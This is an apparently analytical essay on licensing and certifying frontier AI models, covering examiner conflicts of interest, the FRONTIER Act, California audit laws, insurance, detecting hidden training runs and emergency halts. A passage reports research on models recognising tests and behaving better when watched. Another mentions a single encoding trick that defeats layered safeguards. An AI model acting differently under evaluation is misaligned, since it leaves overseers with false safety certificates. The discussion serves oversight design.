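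The examiner should look for weaknesses by attacking the safeguards together, instead of multiplying their separate failure rates. Suppose the developer protects against the pathogen danger with a model trained to refuse, a filter on its answers and a team that monitors accounts, and each misses one dangerous request in 100. If the failures are independent, all three miss the same request one time in a million. But if a single trick, such as writing the request in code, defeats all three, the rate could be close to one in 100.

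The examiner can then grant the certificate, refuse it, or grant it with conditions, such as keeping the model on the developer's own servers. The evidence behind that decision goes out of date. Cihon and colleagues report that certificates are more accurate when examiners assess their subjects continually rather than once. Under the FRONTIER Act, an examiner who learned that an earlier favourable finding no longer held would have seven days to report it. A renewal date is still useful because it requires a new examination even when nothing seems to have changed.

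### What the tests can show

Proving that a model is dangerous is easier than proving that it is safe. One set of usable instructions for a weapon is enough to prove danger. If the model instead refuses 3,000 dangerous requests in a row, a standard statistical rule gives 95% confidence that its failure rate is at most about 3 ÷ 3,000, or one in 1,000. A service that received 10,000 such requests a day could still answer ten of them. The estimate also assumes that real requests resemble the test requests, but an attacker will keep trying new wordings until one works.

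Many tests also don't measure what their names suggest. *Measuring What Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that only 16% used statistical tests to compare results. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that an agent that did nothing scored 38% on the airline tasks in a well-known test of customer service, because some of the tasks were impossible requests for which the right result was to leave the booking unchanged. A licensing examiner who checked for faults like this could fix them.

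A harder problem is that models can often recognise a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one transcript of each kind, the best model would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, against 92% for people. A model that recognises a test won't necessarily behave differently, but there is some evidence that it can. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that, in about 13% of conversations with an automated tester, Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked that it might be in a test. When researchers suppressed its internal representation of being tested, the model misbehaved somewhat more often.

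A certificate could be badly wrong if the agent can tell when it is being tested. Suppose an agent does something harmful in 2% of real tasks, but recognises 80% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. The examiner will measure a failure rate of 0.4%, a fifth of the true rate. Running more tests of the same kind will make the examiner more confident in that figure without correcting it.

Examiners can make tests more realistic by building them from records of real use, and can look inside the model for signs that it distinguishes tests from real use. Neither method is reliable yet, so it seems better to give more weight to safeguards that work however the model behaves, such as a test environment without internet access. Examiners can check these safeguards much as they would check any other computer security.

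### An agency, a private verifier or the developer

A public agency is best placed to test whether an AI system could help someone build weapons, because it can use secret information and doesn't need to keep the developer as a customer. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would give the job to the US Department of Energy, which runs the country's nuclear weapons laboratories. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* says the bill would make testing compulsory for developers above a compute threshold. But agencies struggle to match the salaries that AI companies pay, and a government that dislikes a company could use an examination to punish it.

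In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark propose that the government set the outcomes it wants and license private regulators to achieve them. Each developer would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators, which would compete to find cheaper and better methods. The government would revoke the licence of any regulator that missed the required outcomes. King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, praises the FRONTIER Act for similarly licensing verifiers instead of writing detailed technical standards into law.

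Judging private regulators by their outcomes works best when bad outcomes are common enough to count. A government could compare the crash rates of self-driving cars overseen by two regulators after a few million miles. For catastrophes, the comparison is almost useless. Suppose the government will accept a 0.1% annual chance of catastrophe per developer, and a lax regulator lets each of its three clients run a 1% annual risk. The chance that nothing goes wrong in ten years is 0.99³⁰, or 74%. A regulator whose three clients all met the 0.1% target would have a clean record 97% of the time. Usually both regulators would have clean records, and the government couldn't tell from those records which one was lax.

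The government could instead count lesser failures, such as agents that leave their test environments or safeguards that outside researchers defeat. These happen often enough to compare. But the private regulators would then have a reason to hide them, so the government would need its own source of reports.

The developer can also examine itself under official supervision. This is quick and uses the people who know the system best, but it creates the most obvious conflict of interest, which Cihon and colleagues think audits and liability can sometimes reduce. Most systems covered by the EU's high-risk rules will need only a self-assessment. That is reasonable for harms that a court can trace and a company can pay for.

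### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues on 23 July 2026, according to Obernolte's office. The bill uses all three approaches to some extent and places more duties on larger developers.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
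| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over the past 36 months | Also register, publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly independent audit |
| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending over the same period | Also retain a licensed independent verification organisation (IVO) |

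The yearly audit checks whether a large developer follows its own framework. The auditor needs relevant expertise but no licence. An independent verification organisation (IVO) has the harder job of deciding whether the framework and the way the company is run are good enough. It would also have to cover models that the developer uses only internally, so its remit would include OpenAI's tests.

To get a licence, an IVO would have to submit a plan of its methods and its staff's qualifications to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The official would have to find that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan was adequate. One ground for revoking the licence is that technology has made the IVO's methods obsolete, which is sensible because tests go out of date quickly.

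The IVO would report at least every six months, sending its findings to the developer and the official at the same time so that the developer could not quietly negotiate a softer version first. The developer would have 14 days to explain what it would do about any problems, and the IVO would then have seven days to say whether that was enough. The developer would also have to publish the findings, with secrets removed, within 30 days of receiving them.

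The IVO's verdict would not itself decide whether the developer could release a model. The developer would have to respond to the IVO's recommendations, but the bill leaves later regulations to settle when the developer must carry them out. If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who could order a stop. Under the definitions used here, the bill would license IVOs to audit models rather than license the models themselves.

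The standard is also looser than it looks, because mitigation is acceptable if it makes a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose the certified system's $80 million of expected harm to outsiders in the earlier example came entirely from catastrophes. The system is worth $1,000 million to its buyers, so it would pass easily, and the IVO would have no ground to insist on the $10 million measure that halves the harm. A better standard would require each further precaution that was worth its cost.

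The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) notes that the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, would report every year on the number of licensed IVOs, whether they could meet demand, what kept new ones from entering the market, and how independent they were of the AI industry.

The bill's future is uncertain. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action after its referral to two House committees on the day it was introduced. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported on 29 November that the sponsors were rewriting the bill to preserve stricter state laws and had not released the full new text. Unpassed bills expire when this Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce it. Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports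 that Democrats will then control both chambers, but that the form of the new Congress's work on AI is still unclear.

### Gottheimer's alternative

Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic representative from New Jersey, wants the government to examine AI models itself. He says outside testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace an official review. He and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the bill would require developers to show covered models to the National Security Agency before releasing or substantially changing them. The agency would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to look for capabilities that would help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

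Release would generally depend on following the agency's recommendations, so the proposal is much closer to a licence than the FRONTIER Act. It also goes further than President Trump's order of 2 June, which sets up voluntary testing and expressly rules out compulsory licensing. But if the agency missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. This protects developers from endless delay, but it also lets models through unexamined when the agency has too few staff to meet its deadlines.

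Gottheimer is probably right about weapons, since few private firms could hold the secret information that the best tests would need. The NSA is an odd choice to test for cyberattack risks, though, because it breaks into foreign computers itself and might value a model that does this well. The review also comes before release, so it would miss accidents during internal use, which an IVO would cover. The two bills could work together, with the government testing for weapons risks and private verifiers examining how the company runs its laboratory.

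### How California will approve auditors

California has adopted rules for AI auditors but does not require developers to hire one. Under AB 1405, an auditor must register before selling audits of the controls an AI company needs to comply with state law. Under SB 813, an auditor with proven expertise can also apply for state designation as an independent verification organization (IVO).

SB 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish its criteria for IVOs, according to the enacted text on GovBuddy, a website that tracks legislation. The agency must consider whether an applicant has enough technical staff, manages conflicts of interest and is free from control by the companies it assesses. An IVO can accept payment from those companies at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending an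 IVO, for example after poor cybersecurity or false statements in a report.

AB 1405 is stricter in one way, because it bars unregistered auditors from selling or conducting covered audits. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) gives 1 January 2029 as both the deadline for opening the registry and the start of this ban. Nine days after signing the two laws, Governor Newsom issued an executive order that brought some of the dates forward. Mondaq says the order moved the deadline for the IVO criteria to 1 May 2027, but gives two dates for the registry, 1 May and 1 December 2027. December seems more likely, since Mondaq uses it in its list of deadlines and describes the change as about a year. The ban still starts in 2029.

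To register, an auditor must describe its procedures and qualifications, but the state doesn't have to test its competence. The law bans some conflicts of interest. An auditor can't review its own earlier work, and can't seek or accept a job with a company while auditing it. An earlier draft also barred auditors from joining the company for 12 months after the audit, which would have done more to stop them from going easy on a future employer.

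Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said the state could not expect industry "to simply grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Under the new laws, though, the company still chooses and pays its auditor. The same applies to Illinois's compulsory audits from 2028, though auditors there must be free of financial conflicts, according to the National Law Review. Newsom's order asked for advice by 16 November 2026 on further measures, including placing verifiers inside the laboratories.

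### When the developer chooses and pays

LawAI considers this conflict of interest the main flaw in the FRONTIER Act and similar schemes. Banning fees that depend on the result doesn't remove it, because a verifier that refuses to certify a client may lose next year's contract.

Suppose a verifier has n clients, all worth the same future profit. If it fails one, that client leaves with probability s. If it wrongly passes the client instead, the regulator discovers this with probability d and revokes its licence, which costs it every client. Honesty is more profitable only if

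d × n > s.

Suppose a verifier has four clients, is certain to lose one by giving it a bad report, and would lose all four if caught giving a false pass. The regulator then has to catch more than a quarter of false passes to deter them. If the verifier has only one client, no chance of detection is high enough, because an honest bad report loses the client for certain and a false pass loses it only if someone finds out. Real verifiers also care about doing the job properly and about their reputations. But very few companies would count as very large developers, so each verifier might depend on two or three of them.

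The best evidence on how much this matters comes from factories in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants that the state required to have pollution audits. Normally each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The researchers randomly selected about half the plants for a new system with four changes:

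- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover proper measurements.
- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particles in smoke, but the researchers' own measurements showed that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The plants responded by cutting pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly at the dirtiest plants. Many of the audit firms worked under both systems, so the improvement came from the rules rather than from more honest auditors.

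The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so we can't tell from the experiment how much each one contributed. In the formula, random assignment and central payment reduce s because a plant can't drop an auditor it dislikes, and repeated readings raise d. Adopting only the cheapest change would probably be a mistake.

### The 737 MAX

An employee who certifies their employer's product is like a verifier with only one client. American aviation relies heavily on such employees. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets Boeing employees check much of the company's work on the government's behalf, and did so for the 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a system called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor.

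*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) reports that in a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the flight-control software MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about this, but the committee found no evidence that they told the agency. Boeing later made MCAS more powerful, and key FAA officials did not know about the change. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the authorised employees who responded reported undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

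American airlines had an excellent safety record in the years before the crashes, even though the FAA was already delegating widely. The agency's acting head told senators in 2019 that it would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. But the FAA had trouble supervising a system that its own engineers didn't fully understand. A 2020 law requires the agency to individually approve the company employees who act on its behalf, and allows penalties for managers who interfere with them.

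An AI regulator would know less about the systems it certifies, compared with their developers, than the FAA did compared with Boeing. It could let developers run routine tests, as long as its own staff repeated some of them and examined the most dangerous features directly. The developer's examiners would also need a private way to contact the regulator, since Boeing's examiners were the people who knew about MCAS.

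### Changing the examiner's incentives

A regulator could copy the Gujarat reforms for AI without much difficulty. It could charge developers a fee, choose a licensed verifier at random for each assessment, and pay the verifier from the fees. Developers would object that this gives more outsiders access to their secrets, and that a verifier who knows the company does better work. Assigning each developer the same verifier for three years, then a new one, would answer much of the second objection.

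Random assignment removes competition for clients, which in Hadfield's scheme encourages private regulators to find better methods. The government could restore some of that competition by sending more work to the verifiers that do best in checks, so that they compete to satisfy the government instead of the developers.

The FRONTIER Act lets developers choose their verifier, but the Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce an earlier finding. If a different verifier did this without knowing the first result, it would resemble the repeated readings in Gujarat. Re-checking works well for tests, because a second team can run the same questions on an identical copy of the model. It works less well for the overall verdict, because two honest experts can disagree about whether a company's precautions are adequate, and no instrument can show that a safety case is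 wrong the way one can for a smoke reading.

The bill also gives a verifier a good reason to point out problems. If models it has assessed turn out to be inadequately protected, it would lose its licence unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy. But it would be immune from lawsuits by victims of a catastrophe, except in cases of death or serious injury where wilful misconduct is proved by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, one lawsuit could bankrupt any firm willing to do the job, but with this much immunity, the threat of losing its licence is almost the only incentive a verifier has to do the job well.

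### Insurance in place of a verifier

LawAI would instead require developers to carry liability insurance. The developer would still choose and pay the company that judges it, but an insurer that judged too leniently would lose money. In the 19th century, for example, companies that insured steam boilers sent engineers to inspect them because an explosion cost the insurer more than an inspection did.

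Insurance should work well for harms such as the break-in at Hugging Face, which are fairly small and may happen often enough for insurers to learn from them. A premium that rises after each incident would make a developer more careful. But insurance pays only what a court would make the developer pay, so it does nothing for victims who never learn who harmed them.

The size of the policy limits how much insurance can encourage a firm to prevent catastrophes. In the earlier example, a firm with $50 billion of assets refused a $1 billion measure that would cut the chance of a $500 billion accident by 0.8 percentage points. Suppose the law makes the firm buy $10 billion of cover. The measure would reduce the insurer's expected losses by 0.8% of $10 billion, or $80 million, so the firm's premium would fall by at most that amount. The measure would also reduce the firm's own expected losses by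 $400 million, for a total gain of at most $480 million, and the firm would still refuse it. The policy would have to cover at least $75 billion for the measure to pay for itself.

No insurer is likely to offer that much. Aon, an insurance broker, estimated that the world's reinsurers, which insure other insurers, had $715 billion in capital at the end of 2024. They need that capital to cover hurricanes, earthquakes and all the other risks they insure. Nuclear power has had the same difficulty for decades. American reactor operators must each buy about $500 million of insurance and contribute to a shared fund after an accident. Together, the insurance and the fund would provide roughly $16 billion, whereas Japan's government put the cost of the Fukushima disaster at about $190 billion in 2016.

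An insurer may also be too lax about a disaster that would bankrupt it because, like the developer, it can lose no more than it owns. And it has no past AI catastrophes to base its premiums on, so it would have to rely on the same uncertain tests as a verifier. Compulsory insurance is a good addition for losses in the millions or low billions, but for larger losses it can't replace an examiner whose decision doesn't depend on whether anyone could pay for the damage.

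### Too few examiners

Certification can't work if developers can't find an examiner. The European Union had this problem with medical devices after stricter rules took effect in May 2021. The rules required many devices to get new certificates from private examiners, known as notified bodies, which themselves needed new approval. By October 2022, manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications, and the examiners had issued 1,990 certificates. Most applications took 13 to 18 months. Only 36 notified bodies had approval under the new rules when the European Commission proposed a delay in January 2023.

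Hospitals risked losing devices they had used safely for years, so the EU extended the deadlines to the end of 2027 for higher-risk devices and the end of 2028 for the rest. Meanwhile, manufacturers could keep selling many older products under their old certificates. A new AI model has no old certificate, so if no examiner were available, the regulator would have to delay its release or allow it without an examination.

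The newsletter amuse on X, which is sceptical of the FRONTIER Act, argues that a shortage of examiners could have the same effect as a ban. It proposes that verifiers publish their waiting times and that developers be able to take evidence from one verifier to another. Both are good ideas, but if Congress made switching easier, developers could also look for a lenient verifier, so re-checks would matter more.

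The bill limits demand for verifiers by covering very few companies. If ten developers needed two reports a year, verifiers would have to produce 20, which a handful of firms could probably manage. Requiring a licence for every model above 10²⁶ operations could mean examining dozens of models a year by 2028, many of them repeatedly. The bill also delays the duty to hire an IVO until a year after the first IVO with spare capacity gets its licence. But a single IVO with room for one client would set that deadline for every developer, so it would be safer to wait until there was enough capacity for all the developers covered.

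Having fewer clients also makes verifiers more dependent on each one, as the formula shows, so random assignment matters more under a narrow law than a broad one. Few people can test a frontier model, and AI companies want to hire most of them. A government that plans to require examinations in 2028 should pay to train examiners now, and could start by sending them to work alongside the public laboratories that already run voluntary tests of models.

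## How a government stops an uncertified system

Failing an examination, or never applying for one, does not by itself stop a developer from running its system. Britain can enforce the MOT rule fairly easily because cars use public roads and carry number plates. A police camera reads the plate, a database shows whether the car has a certificate, and a court can fine the driver up to £1,000. AI models have no number plates, and some never leave the company that built them. To enforce a licensing law, a government has to find the system, prove that the law covers it, stop it, and punish the developer heavily enough to deter others.

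### Finding the system

Registration identifies companies that are willing to be identified. The FRONTIER Act's register of large developers would be public, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. A company with a well-known chatbot would struggle to stay off it. But the register wouldn't show whether a listed company is training a model it hasn't declared.

Large training runs need so much equipment that they are hard to hide. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip, as in the earlier example, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would keep about 29,000 chips busy for 100 days. They would draw roughly 40 megawatts, about as much as 30,000 American homes. The data centre would know who had rented the chips and the power company would know where the electricity went, but neither would necessarily know whether the customer was training a new model or using an existing one.

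Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) was the first detailed proposal for detecting undeclared training runs. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model held in its memory, and the developer would keep records of every training run. An inspector would later pick some chips and ask the developer which declared run had produced each snapshot. The inspector could repeat a short stretch of that run to see whether it gave the same result. A snapshot that matched no declared run would be evidence of an undeclared one.

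The inspector would not have to check many chips. If a hidden run uses k of a country's N chips and the inspector checks m at random, the chance of reaching at least one of them is

1 − (1 − k/N)^m.

Suppose the country has a million chips and the inspector checks 100 a month. The inspector would have a 95% chance of discovering a run on 29,000 chips in the first month. If the developer used only 5,000 chips, the monthly chance would fall to 39%, but the run would take 19 months and the inspector would almost certainly find it before it finished.

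Inspecting a sample of chips works only for chips that the inspector knows about, so Shavit's scheme also needs a registry that tracks each chip from the factory. Smuggled chips would never appear in the sample. The US Commerce Department spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, for suspected chip smuggling, and put it on a trade blacklist on 23 November 2026, according to Lau and colleagues. A registry of owners can also miss people who rent the chips. On 16 November the department issued a rule to close a loophole that had let Chinese developers use restricted chips in overseas data centres.

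Nvidia, which makes most of the leading AI chips, now plans to require some overseas cloud companies to verify where their chips are. One way to do this is to time a chip's reply to a trusted server. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,500 kilometres from the server, because no signal travels faster than light. This would reveal that a chip had moved to another continent, but not what the chip was doing.

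Since 2023, developers have also begun using much more computing for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results. During this training, most of the chips are running the model rather than changing it, and they can be spread across several places, so training looks more like ordinary use. Baker, Kulp and colleagues, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), describe six ways to check compliance, including security features inside chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and whistleblower programmes. They warn that many of the technologies do not exist yet or have not faced a serious attempt to defeat them. A government passing a law today would have to rely mainly on company records, data-centre reports and people.

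People can report things that no chip log would show. Illinois bans large developers from punishing employees who report catastrophic risks or breaches of its law, and requires developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, according to the National Law Review. Connecticut's 2026 law also protects whistleblowers who work on frontier models, according to Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity and Reactions from the Trump Administration*. If 200 employees knew about a hidden model and each had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, there would be an 87% chance that at least one of them did. Their decisions wouldn't really be independent, because they would have the same managers and often own stock in the company. A small secret team would also be harder to catch this way than a large one.

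Incident reports can also reveal an uncertified system, though usually after it has hurt someone. Illinois gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The time runs from when the developer has enough information to believe that an incident has happened. Such a deadline would have shortened the wait in the Medicare case, if the law had covered that kind of incident, but it would not have brought an earlier warning of the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI noticed the attack too late.

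### Models used only inside the company

Internal use is harder to find because there is no product for a customer or an official to notice. The 2026 break-ins also began with internal use, and several laws and bills do not cover it.

The EU's AI Act applies mainly to models that a company puts on the European market, and it exempts research and testing before then. Two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a dangerous system slowed or shut down. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers only systems offered to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. It would probably not have covered the breach that prompted it, which began in a test and involved an unreleased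 model.

Illinois requires large developers to manage the risks of internal use from 2028. But it counts losing control of a model as a critical incident only if the loss of control causes death or bodily injury, and neither break-in injured anyone. The FRONTIER Act has no such condition. It would also require large developers to report catastrophic risks from models they use only internally, and would let the Secretary of Commerce restrict that use.

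A duty to report still depends on the developer noticing the problem and admitting it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed on 30 November that outside evaluators get the same kind of access as employees, and that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve future models. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) says Anthropic already works with evaluators inside the company. Evaluators who can read internal messages and watch experiments are much more likely to notice an undeclared model than an inspector who visits twice a year. But they might come to see the company as its employees do, so they need the same protection from its influence as any other examiner.

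### Proving that the law covers it

Once officials have found a system, they have to show that it needed a certificate and didn't have one. They can check a register for the certificate, but showing that the system needed one can be much harder because the developer holds most of the evidence. If the law uses a compute threshold, officials need to know how many chips the developer used, for how long and how efficiently.

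The wording of the law can make an uncertified system easier to stop. Under the bill text from the U.S. House of Representatives, a developer has to count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, as well as the first training run, toward the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A company that used 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model and another 2 × 10²⁵ to improve it would therefore be over the threshold, even if it called the second stage something other than training.

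The European Commission can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model, test the model, and fine the developer for refusing or for giving false information. These powers help when the developer is known and has an office or customers in Europe, but they help less when a website offers a powerful model of unknown origin. Testers could show that the model performed as well as licensed ones, but training methods improve so fast that this wouldn't prove how much computing power was used to train it.

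The law could reasonably presume that such a model is covered unless its developer produces training records. Serious developers keep these records anyway, so the presumption would add little burden for honest ones. Without it, the developers with the worst records would be the hardest to prosecute.

Under a licensing law, a regulator could stop an unlicensed AI model without showing that it was about to cause a disaster, just as the police can stop an unlicensed driver without showing that they are about to hit someone. This is a large advantage, and most of the American proposals lack it because they let the government stop a model for being dangerous but not for being uncertified.

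### Who may order a halt

Since 2 August 2026, EU law has let the European Commission ask the maker of a general-purpose model, including a frontier model, to restrict, withdraw or recall it where this is "necessary and appropriate". The Commission can first hold talks with the company and accept binding promises instead. A company that refuses faces a fine, which it can challenge in the EU's courts.

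The table compares this with the two most detailed American proposals and with the export-control power that the United States used in June.

| Power | Who decides | What the decision-maker needs to find | How the developer can object |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, in force | European Commission | That restricting or withdrawing the model is necessary and appropriate | EU courts |
| FRONTIER Act, a bill | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk | A hearing at the department, then a federal court |
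| Anthropic's October draft | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks | A foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people | It argues its case before the judge decides |
| US export controls, in force | Commerce Department | That foreign access needs a licence | Very limited court review |

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could issue a provisional order after only a preliminary judgement that the risk was imminent. The developer would normally get a warning and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary could skip this if there was no time. The order would take effect as soon as the developer received it and would last up to 45 days. The developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request. The Secretary would also have to show that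 adequate evidence supported the order.

To continue the halt, the Secretary would need a written finding with reasons. The final order would last 90 days, and each renewal would need a new finding based on the facts at the time. An order could cover just part of what a developer does, such as letting a model use the internet. It would have to describe the conditions for lifting it, so the developer would know what to work towards.

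The main weakness is that the same official, the Secretary, would issue the order, appoint the hearing officer and decide the result. No court could review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, except on constitutional grounds. A court could overturn the final order only if it was arbitrary or unlawful. A Secretary with a grudge could keep a product off the market for weeks before any judge looked at the evidence.

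Anthropic's draft bill, by contrast, would limit the government's power to stop a model. Politico published the draft on 16 October, after the company had been showing it to members of Congress. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The list leaves out chemical weapons, so helping someone make a nerve agent would apparently not be enough. The Commerce Department could only ask a judge to act, and every other federal agency would lose the power to suspend a model.

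Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, adds that the judge would decide "without deference" to the department or to the independent evaluators. The judge would have to consider how much a halt would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objects that the draft doesn't also require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model running. A judge would probably consider that anyway, but a law about emergencies should mention both harms.

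Suppose a model is worth $1 billion a month to its users, and there is a 2% chance that it will cause a $500 billion accident in the next month. Waiting a month for a court's judgment would expose the public to $10 billion of expected harm to preserve $1 billion of value to users. With these values, an immediate halt is worthwhile if the chance of an accident is above 0.2%. Judges can issue temporary orders within days in other kinds of case, but they could act that quickly here only if the law let them rely on incomplete evidence.

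The calculation leaves out the danger that a government will misuse the power. Anthropic has reason to worry about this, because the Trump administration banned it from the Pentagon in February 2026 and forced it to suspend its best models in June. A sensible compromise would let an official stop a model immediately but require an independent judge to approve the halt within, say, two weeks. If the official was wrong, a two-week halt would cost the users in the example about $0.5 billion.

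Both proposals also require a risk of catastrophe before the government can stop a model. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) observes that no incident the leading laboratories have disclosed caused $1 billion of damage or widespread deaths. Because the test concerns what a model might do next, a small break-in could still be evidence of a large risk, but officials would have to make that argument under great time pressure. If a very large developer refused to hire a verifier, the FRONTIER Act would let the government fine it up to $1 million a day but not switch off the model for that reason alone.

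None of the American proposals was law at the start of December. Anthropic told lawmakers it would rewrite the part of its draft that overrides state laws (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Trahan's rewrite of the FRONTIER Act would also widen incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Amodei's proposals of 30 November go further than the October draft because they would let the government block training or use when a model's capabilities passed set limits without matching progress on safety. That is closer to a licence, since the company would have to improve its safeguards before continuing.

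An order to stop a system is useful only if the developer can carry it out. A company can switch off its own servers, but it might not know where all its agents are or what they have left running on other people's machines. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to maintain a working way to stop their systems. Regulators should test this in advance with drills.

### The suspension of June 2026

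The United States has already halted two frontier models without an AI licensing law. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which the company had released three days earlier. The order used export controls, which normally stop companies from selling sensitive technology abroad without a licence.

Those rules treat letting a foreigner use controlled technology inside the United States as an export. The order therefore covered foreign customers, foreigners living in America and Anthropic's non-citizen employees, according to HEAL Security, which calls it the first use of this power against a commercial AI model. EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time. So the company cut off everyone,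 and Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* confirms that this included American customers.

The department withdrew the restriction on 30 June, after 18 days. It told Anthropic by letter that a licence was "no longer required" for the two models, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic said the same day, in a post that Willison (2026) reproduces, that it would begin restoring access on 1 July.

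The episode shows that a government can stop a model very quickly, as supporters of emergency powers want, when the company runs it on its own servers and is willing to obey the law. Officials did not have to search for the model or prove that it had crossed a safety threshold.

But the method worked partly by accident. The order restricted only foreigners, and Americans lost access because Anthropic couldn't tell the two groups apart. A company that checked passports could have kept serving American customers, including dangerous ones, and its American employees could have kept using the model internally. An export rule is a poor substitute for a safety rule if the danger doesn't depend on the user's nationality.

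Export controls offer a developer little protection. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most decisions made under it from the usual court review of agency decisions, and it doesn't require the Commerce Department to publish a safety standard for AI models. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A licensing law could provide such a process while still letting the government act quickly.

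Under the FRONTIER Act, federal officials, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through the act's own emergency orders. The act might not prevent another order like the one in June, because officials could give a different reason, such as the risk of foreign spying. To prevent that, Congress would have to write the limit more broadly.

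### Models that anyone can download

A government can order the developer and large hosting sites to remove an open-weight model's files, but it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

The FRONTIER Act tries to deal with copies by extending an emergency order to modified versions of a model and to new models trained largely on its outputs. The order would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knew about the order and acted with them. It would probably not bind a stranger who had downloaded the model independently. Export controls have a similar gap, because they generally don't apply to information already public.

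A government can still do more to stop a large model than a small one. A model with a trillion parameters needs about 500 gigabytes of memory even when compressed to four bits per parameter, so most people would have to rent several data-centre chips to run it. Cloud companies could refuse to host it, which would stop many users but not a well-funded criminal group. A model with 27 billion parameters needs only about 14 gigabytes at the same compression. Willison ran one of that size on his laptop in November, and cloud companies cannot prevent this kind of use.

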